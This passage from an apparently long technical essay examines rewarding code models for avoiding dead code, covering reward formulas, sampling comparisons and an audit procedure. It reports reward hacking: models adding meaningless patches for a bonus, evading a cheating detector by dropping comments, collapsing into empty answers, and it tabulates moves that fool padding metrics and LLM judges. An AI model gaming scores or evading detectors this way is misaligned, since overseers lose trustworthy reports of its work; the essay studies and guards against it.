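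A correct edit the same size as the developer's earns 0.75. A model that changes nothing can earn about 0.6. Its edit size is almost zero, so the first factor is close to 1, and if the old function still builds, it passes all the old tests, which makes the second factor 0.6. The reward for a correct edit falls to the same 0.6 when $D_m$ reaches twice $D_h$, which happens if the model changes only about 40% more characters and 40% more lines than the developer did.

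Olmo 3 7B, which edited most heavily of the five models studied, was trained with this reward on 355 Rust editing tasks. It then did often leave the code alone, returning the function unchanged in 20% of the test tasks. This often failed, because the old function built in only 19% to 37% of those cases, depending on which model had written it. The trained model also became less likely to make small changes that the task required, such as updating a renamed type. Rewarding the model for passing the old tests only when its edit also passes a new one would remove most of the incentive to leave code unchanged.

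Even so, the reward seems to have worked. On code written by the other four models, the share of edits that passed all tests rose by 2 to 8 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues measure edit size on a scale from 0 for the smallest of seven models' edits to 1 for the largest. The average fell from 0.45–0.54 to 0.15–0.24. Part of this drop comes from the model not editing at all, so the fairer comparison uses only tasks it solved both before and after training. On those tasks, the average fell from 0.24–0.35 to 0.14–0.25. A prompt asking for minimal changes had no consistent effect on the same model.

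The formula needs a human edit for comparison, which many training tasks have. Without one, a size penalty can't distinguish a large task from a padded solution. *BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the patch up to a cap, and uses the result to train a reward model. The cap keeps the penalty from outweighing the tests, but once a patch reaches it, further padding adds no penalty. The reward model is given only the patch and not the bug, so it can't judge how much code the repair needed.

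BOOSTAPR also spreads the reward over the edited lines, giving more to those that seem to have mattered. This could suit a dead-code penalty, because an analyser reports exactly which lines are dead and training could discourage only those. But the system as designed labels every edited line in a passing patch as good, including unnecessary ones.

### Whether any experiment isolates dead code

None of these experiments does, as the table shows.

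| Experiment | What the quality part measures | Dead code it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | any MyPy finding | unreachable code at most |
| Robeyns and Aitchison | findings from Vulture and other analysers | unused functions, classes, variables and imports |
| Ouyang and colleagues | the Pylint score | unreachable code, unused variables and imports |
| Li and colleagues (BitsAI-Fix) | surplus replacement blocks | none specifically |
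| Zhong and colleagues | characters and lines changed | none specifically |
| Li and colleagues (BOOSTAPR) | size of the patch | none specifically |

The wider literature doesn't seem to fill the gap. Kadam's review of 628 studies includes 124 on training, most of which aim to improve speed or security. The reinforcement-learning methods he singles out for comparison, PurpCode, SecCoderX and Afterburner, have the same aims. Only 15 of the 124 studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve, so if one of the 124 had reduced dead code by accident, we probably wouldn't know.

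The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A team could train the same model three times: with a reward only for passing tests, with a gated penalty on dead lines added, and with a gated penalty on total lines instead. The team could then use removal tests to measure how much unneeded code each model leaves. The third run matters because line count is a simpler measure and might work just as well.

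### Cleaner training data

A developer can also train the model to imitate programs that someone has already checked and cleaned. This avoids the problem of balancing rewards, because the model is not trained on the score.

Training on examples instead of a reward has had mixed results so far. Yao and colleagues trained the same models on reference solutions without MyPy findings. The 7B model's rate of clean programs rose from 15.8% to 86.9%, compared with 92.3% for REAL, but the share of problems it solved fell from 59.0% to 52.6%. The 0.5B model improved on both measures. In the BitsAI-Fix experiments, ordinary training on examples reduced redundant repairs only from 10.00% to 9.25%, while reinforcement learning with the penalty reduced them to 1.72%.

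One plausible reason for the difference is that a model can copy the type annotations it sees in every example, but a clean repair doesn't show the surplus edit its author left out. If this is right, cleaned data would help less with dead code than with annotations. A developer could compensate by training the model on pairs of the same solution, with and without its dead lines, and teaching it to prefer the shorter one.

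### Choosing among several programs

The last alternative is best-of-n, which leaves the model unchanged. In Kadam's version, the system discards programs that fail the visible tests and delivers the remaining program with the fewest analyser findings. Kadam compared this with three kinds of training on two of Google's Gemma 4 models. The first trained the model to imitate solutions that passed the tests and had no findings. The second trained it on pairs of passing solutions to prefer the one with fewer findings. The third used GRPO with a reward that combined passing the tests with having no findings.

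To keep the comparison fair, every method except the single answer got four model calls, and the trained models used them for the same sampling and ranking. Kadam also tested a loop in which the model revises its program in response to the analysers' reports. "Issues" are maintainability problems per 1,000 lines, and the HumanEval+ columns give the share of problems solved:

| Method | Issues, 31B model | Issues, 26B model | HumanEval+, 31B model | HumanEval+, 26B model |
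|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 26.5 | 28.9 | 96.1% | 89.2% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 20.7 | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| Imitating clean solutions | 16.7 | 18.1 | 87.4% | 88.7% |
| Preferring cleaner solutions | 15.1 | 16.7 | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| GRPO | 12.9 | 14.0 | 88.3% | 92.9% |
| Revision loop | 10.2 | 10.8 | 86.1% | 84.1% |

Training clearly beats best-of-four sampling on the analysers' own counts, and GRPO beats the other kinds of training. Training's advantage over sampling almost disappears on measures that the analysers don't compute. Kadam used four of these: the complexity of each function, a quality rating by another language model, and two security benchmarks that run attacks on the code. With three kinds of training and two models, there were 24 comparisons with best-of-four. Training was clearly better in two, clearly worse in one, and about the same in 21. People who rated a sample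 of the programs saw no clear difference either.

The revision loop's code had the fewest issues of all, but the language model rated it lower than best-of-four code for every model in the main comparison, so removing the issues an analyser reports evidently doesn't guarantee better code.

We may learn little about training from the fall in the 31B model's HumanEval+ scores. HumanEval+ is old, the models have probably seen its problems, and a model that starts at 96% has little room to improve. On programming contests held after these models' training data ended, none of the methods did clearly better or worse than a single answer.

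Kadam then ran 66 published techniques on the 31B model, and 51 did better than a single answer on the quality they were meant to improve. Only one clearly beat best-of-n, which is about as many as chance would produce, and 22 were clearly worse. Many published gains therefore probably come from extra computation rather than the technique itself. A team that trains against dead code should report how its model compares with the untrained one when both get the same number of samples.

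A general instruction to improve quality was no substitute, because with a single call it raised the number of issues on all four models in the main comparison, by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines. Instructions did make code less verbose in SlopCodeBench, but those listed specific wasteful patterns, while Kadam's named only the quality to improve. A specific prompt such as "leave no unused functions" might well work better than a general one such as "write maintainable code".

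Unlike training, sampling makes every request more expensive, because the model has to write several programs instead of one. A company that can afford only one program per request therefore still has a reason to train. For a team that already samples several programs, adding a dead-code count to the ranking is much cheaper than a training run and easy to undo if the count turns out to be wrong.

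## How the scores can be gamed, and how to notice

A model can raise every padding score described so far without writing better code, sometimes by adding one line. Nobody seems to have published a training run on a dead-code measure alone, so there is no recorded case of a model gaming one. But people and models have gamed similar measures, and those cases suggest what to watch for.

### Five moves on the example module

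None of these changes makes the 40-line module more useful to the person who asked for `to_cents`, and the last makes it worse.

| Move | Effect | What it fools | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call `format_cents` once and log the result | Reachable-code ratio rises from 72.5% to 92.7% (38 of 41 lines) | The ratio and the count of unreachable lines | A repeated removal test |
| Add 40 lines of reachable filler | Ratio rises to 86.3% (69 of 80 lines) | The ratio | Total length, removal tests |
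| Put the final `return` under a condition that is always true | Ratio rises to 80.5% (33 of 41 lines), because block C now looks reachable | The ratio and the count | Coverage, removal tests |
| Print `label` | Data-flow completeness rises from 86% to 100% | Any data-flow check that treats printed text as an output | Outputs fixed in advance, a repeated removal test |
| Delete block F when the task asked for it but no test covers it | Share of lines that the tests need rises from 25% to 33% | Removal tests, mutation scores, length penalties | Tests with malformed prices, human reviewers |

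Fixing the entry points in advance does not prevent the first move, because the new call is inside `to_cents`. The call also makes the helper look needed in a simple removal test, since deleting only `format_cents` makes the call crash. The test has to delete the call first and then, with the call still gone, delete the helper. The printed `label` protects block D in the same way. A harness could fail any program that prints unexpected text, but the model could then use `label` in a condition that never changes the result.

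Removal tests catch the first four moves and encourage the fifth. Deleting block F would not lower a dead-code count, since all of it is live, and would reduce the reachable-code ratio to 63%. The risk comes from broader measures, which penalise any code the tests don't need.

A model could learn to do this without planning it. If one of its samples happens to end by printing a formatted price, that sample scores slightly higher, and GRPO can then magnify the difference.

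### A line target for students

The clearest recorded case involves people using coding agents. Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied a university course in which 18 pairs of students had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines. The median project had 11,115 lines. Three teams met the target, and all three did so with generated code that their applications never used:

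- In DeliveryFast, a script had written seven files of 3,999 functions each. With the script, this filler made up 99.5% of the project's 137,733 lines, which left 742 lines of actual application.
- A second team had generated 13,000 tests that checked facts such as whether 179 is at most 1,000. These tests and their script were 97% of the project.
- The third team, which was making a game, had 920 content files copied from a few templates. They accounted for 29% of its lines, and the scripts that generated content added about 11,000 more.

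A reachability check would easily find the filler in DeliveryFast and in the game, because nothing refers to it. But it could miss the 13,000 tests. A test runner starts each of them, so all of that code is live if tests count as entry points.

The researchers' own check for unreachable files has the opposite problem of flagging legitimate code. It flagged files in 17 of the 18 projects, but manual inspection of those files found no padding outside the three padded projects. Some of the flagged code was database migrations or entry points that a web framework calls. At least 14 of the 17 flagged projects were therefore false alarms, and a penalty based on this check would have fallen mostly on teams that had done nothing wrong.

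The audit probably missed some padding too. Pinto and colleagues first noticed the padding because some files repeated the same few lines thousands of times, and they say their checks would have missed long but varied functions. A current model could write such functions without much difficulty.

The students, not the agents, had an incentive to reach the line target, so the study provides little evidence about what a model would learn from a reward. When one student asked how to reach 100,000 lines, the agent suggested generating them automatically and wrote the script. In the game project, the agent warned that numbered files created only to reach the target would be artificial inflation, and the team added them anyway. These cases do show how little effort it now takes to meet a line count, and training reinforces easy ways to raise a score.

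### A reward for more edits

Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a case from model training. The model suggests changes while a developer types, and it can propose several separate edits, or patches, at once. The team wanted more of these multi-patch suggestions, so one version of the reward added 0.1 for a response with two patches or 0.2 for three or more, and subtracted 0.1 for a response with only one. A response earned the bonus only if a language model also rated its quality at least 0.7 out of 1.

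The team compared nine models trained with some form of the bonus and nine trained without it. With the bonus, the median number of edits was higher (1.41 versus 1.33), but the acceptance rate on the team's main offline benchmark was lower (30.7% versus 34.4%). The models trained with the bonus had learned to add meaningless patches, such as trivial comments, and Microsoft removed the bonus.

The two groups differed in other ways, and the rejection rate was also slightly lower with the bonus, so the numbers alone are weak evidence. The trivial comments are stronger evidence, but dead-code tools miss them because they ignore comments. The quality threshold did not prevent them either, so a gate based on a language model's opinion may be much easier to get past than one based on tests.

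Results in the same report hint that penalising harmless excess can hurt performance. Some models lost reward only for serious faults in their patches, while others also lost it for inefficient patches. Across twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model), the first group generally did better at completing code. The team's report gives one possible explanation, which is that replacing a line with an identical one may serve as a kind of intermediate reasoning. This comparison doesn't isolate the cause either, but it is a reason to check whether a padding penalty removes something the model was using.

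### Metrics as targets in software engineering

Software managers had this problem long before language models. *Getting what you measure*, by Bouwers, Visser and van Deursen, lists "treating the metric" as one of four common pitfalls in using software metrics to manage projects. It means changing the software only to improve the number. Vulture's suggested replacement for `if False:` is a small example.

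Test coverage is the best-studied metric of this kind. Many organisations set a minimum, assuming that tests which run more of the code will find more bugs. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) found a moderate to high correlation between coverage and effectiveness when the number of tests was ignored, but only a low to moderate one among suites of the same size. Stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding poorly tested code but should not be a quality target.

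A similar distinction probably applies to dead code. The list of flagged lines can be useful to someone who will look at them, even if the total is a poor target. Coverage also shows that much of a metric's apparent value can come from size. If programs with more dead lines turn out to be worse, that could be partly because they are longer.

### Language models as judges of code

An alternative to counting is to have another language model judge the quality of the code. After the patch bonus failed, Microsoft's team decided to handle trade-offs of this kind in the judge's instructions rather than with fixed rules. This can work only if the judge doesn't give higher scores for padding.

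Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this almost directly. They took correct and incorrect solutions to programming contest problems and added working functions that nothing called, like block B. They then asked language models whether each program was correct. These are the results for Python programs with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge:

| Uncalled functions added | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
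|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 44.9% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 46.7% |

The judge accepted more than half of the wrong programs when eight useless functions were added. Asking it to write test cases first did not remove the bias, at least when one function was added.

Adding a single function had no consistent effect across the judges, and it made GPT-4o less likely to accept correct Python programs (77.7% instead of 84.7%). The programs with eight added functions were more than five times as long as the originals, so the judge may have been responding to length rather than to the functions themselves.

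Judges can favour unrequested behaviour too. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding that a judge was too strict on partially correct code because it demanded unnecessary error handling. Such a judge would probably prefer the example module with block F to the ten-line version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that judges give too much credit for conventional names, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs. In one of its examples, a component subscribes to events and never unsubscribes, so its memory use keeps growing. A length penalty might lead a model to drop this kind of clean-up code.

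Most of the judges that Moon and colleagues tested are now about two years old, and newer ones vary a lot in how sensitive they are to irrelevant changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), a Claude model reacted to only 1 of 129 control edits, while a DeepSeek model reacted to 27 of 180. This suggests that judges don't have to be sensitive to irrelevant changes, although these edits were not padding. A judge that ignores such edits can still weigh code qualities differently from developers. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges gave less weight than developers to explicit, clear code, both in completions and in edits.

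A judge's accuracy also depends on its prompt. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed the prompt but kept the code the same. Adding a distraction to the prompt lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test-writing tasks from 77.5% to 62.5%. A team that changes its judging prompt during a training run can't safely compare scores from before and after the change.

A judge's score can also stay high when a model's output gets much worse. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, examined two trained versions of a model that wrote invalid Python on 63% to 67% of attempts. For one of them, a strong judge accepted at least one of 32 answers on 93.95% of problems, compared with 96.67% before training. Allowing 32 tries hides many failures, but the judge was also wrong about many answers. With 128 tries, it accepted at least one answer on 96% of problems, while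 at least one answer passed the tests on only 28%.

### Detectors used as penalties

Even an accurate detector can become harmful when a model trains against it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, studied detectors of cheating, such as printing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO and this reward:

$$\text{Reward} = R - \lambda \psi$$

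$R$ is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise. $\psi$ is the detector's score, from 0 (honest) to 1 (cheating), and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

One of the detectors appended a question about whether the model had responded truthfully, and read the model's internal activity at that point. With $\lambda = 10$, measured cheating fell almost to zero and stayed there. But the model also produced more empty solutions. Their average share rose from 41% after 120 training steps to 74% after 240 and 90% after 360, while honest passing solutions fell from 18.5% of attempts to 2.2%.

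The likely cause is that the penalties on honest code had become too large. Late in the first 120 steps, honest passing programs received an average penalty of 1.99, about twice their reward for passing. An empty answer gets no reward for passing, but its total score is higher if its own penalty is small. The detector score had a weight of 10, so a score of only 0.2 was enough for a penalty of 2. Only 2.9% of the honest programs had a detector score of 0.5 or more, so a count of clear false alarms would not have revealed the problem.

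The equivalent for dead code would be an analyser that wrongly flags a line or two in most programs, combined with a heavy penalty for each flagged line. Rewards for quality alone have already led models to write empty programs. A correctness gate with a capped penalty would remove the incentive to do so.

After Jiang and colleagues refitted the same detector on more complete labels, it no longer caused this collapse. Over steps 260 to 360, 26.2% of attempts were honest passes, compared with 6.2% with the original detector. Lowering the weight instead left much of the cheating in place. In a harder setting, where some training problems had wrong tests, 82% of passing solutions involved cheating under plain GRPO. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the figure was still 53% with this detector and 81% with another.

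A second detector, which looked only at which words appeared in the final files, failed in a different way. At first it ranked a cheating program above an honest one about 96% of the time, but by step 240 this had fallen to 14%, far worse than guessing. The model had largely stopped writing comments in its shortcuts, and the detector now scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5. Cheating had returned and made up 46% of the passing programs in training, mostly in a few runs. A detector not used in the reward still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

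Not every simple detector was so easy to evade. One that used 22 features of the code and tests, including whether the expected outputs appeared in the program, held cheating to 1.2% of passing solutions over steps 140 to 240. This is mildly encouraging for code analysers, which also look at structure. But a model trained against a dead-code analyser can evade it more easily than these models could evade their detector, by switching to live padding.

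The cheating in these experiments came from prompts that explicitly allowed it, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary training. The model took shortcuts in 0.9% of attempts when the prompt did not suggest them and it could not edit the tests. When it could edit the tests, removing the words "by any means necessary" from the prompt made little difference, and it still took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts.

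### An audit procedure

As that last result suggests, the team should first make the tests read-only, because the correctness gate is of little use if the model can change what counts as correct. Before training starts, the team should also freeze the analyser's version, the entry points and the outputs, and save the starting model for comparison.

**One measure should stay out of the reward.** It should fail in different ways from the measure in the reward. A second reachability tool would be a poor choice, because the first three moves in the table would work against it too. Removal tests or comparisons on fresh inputs would be better. The word-based detector in *HACKTRACE* is good evidence for this step, since the unused detector kept working after the trained one failed. The team should not use the measure to choose between checkpoints either. Microsoft did this with a set of 19 test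 cases and acknowledges that the chosen models' scores on it are not independent evidence of quality.

**Tracking total length beside the ratio can reveal padding.** The useful figure is the average number of statements in passing programs, on tasks the model solved both before and after training. Otherwise, a change in which tasks the model solves could look like a change in padding. In the example, 40 lines of filler raise the ratio by 14 points but double the length. In the student projects, removing the filler cuts the total from about 781,000 lines to 380,000. No published training run seems to have used length to detect this kind of gaming. A length check would also miss the moves that add only one line.

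**The team can run removal tests on a sample of patches.** Patches on SWE-bench Verified average 4.5 units, so testing 200 of them takes about 900 test runs for each model. The longer tasks in DeepSWE would take about 5,600. Repeating the deletions until nothing more can be removed takes additional runs, but it is the only way to catch the protected helper. Nobody has yet used removal tests on a model trained against dead code. Removal tests encourage the loss of error handling, so the sample also needs fresh inputs. The team can run the old model's program, the new model's program and the reference solution on malformed input and look at where they disagree.

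**People should compare programs without knowing which model wrote them.** Both programs in each pair should pass the tests and appear in random order. Robeyns and Aitchison's comparison used 159 pairs, which is enough to detect a strong preference but not a slight one, because the margin of error is up to about 8 percentage points. Human ratings may not confirm an improvement in the analysers' counts, as Kadam found. Reviewers should answer a separate question about whether anything is missing, because a program without its error handling can look pleasantly short.

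Tidy padding may impress people too. A harder test would be to have them modify each program, as Romano and colleagues did with their students, but that takes much longer. A language model could judge extra pairs if the team keeps the prompt fixed, shows each pair in both orders, and checks a sample of its verdicts against people's.

Somebody should also use the model. In one round of Microsoft's tests, two candidate models met all the numerical criteria, including those from a live experiment with users. Hands-on testers then found that the models made suggestions too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated code.

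**Decide in advance what would stop the run.** These signs seem the most useful:

| Sign | What it may mean | Has it appeared in training? |
|---|---|---|
| More empty or nearly empty answers | Honest code costs more than it earns | Yes, in *HACKTRACE* |
| The average penalty on clean, passing programs approaches the reward for passing | The detector has too many false alarms for its weight | Yes, in *HACKTRACE* |
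| The trained measure improves while the held-out measure gets worse | The model is evading the trained measure | Yes, in *HACKTRACE* |
| More programs fail a syntax check | Training is damaging the model | Yes, in Fetanat's study |
| The reachable-code ratio and total length both rise | The model is adding filler | Not recorded |
| More print calls, log calls or conditions that are always true | The model is making dead code look live | Not recorded |
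| More failures on malformed input | The model is deleting error handling | Not recorded |

The syntax check takes the least effort of these, because it needs no tests and doesn't run the program. Fetanat recommends reporting its result beside every score from a judge.

It is unclear how well any of the signs would work as warnings during a run. Jiang and colleagues let their runs continue and analysed the collapse afterwards, and individual runs varied a lot. One run, with a detector that worked well on average, produced only empty answers at step 120, but by step 240 only 17% were empty. It would therefore be sensible to pause when a sign appears, look at some of the programs, and abandon the run only if the next check is also bad.
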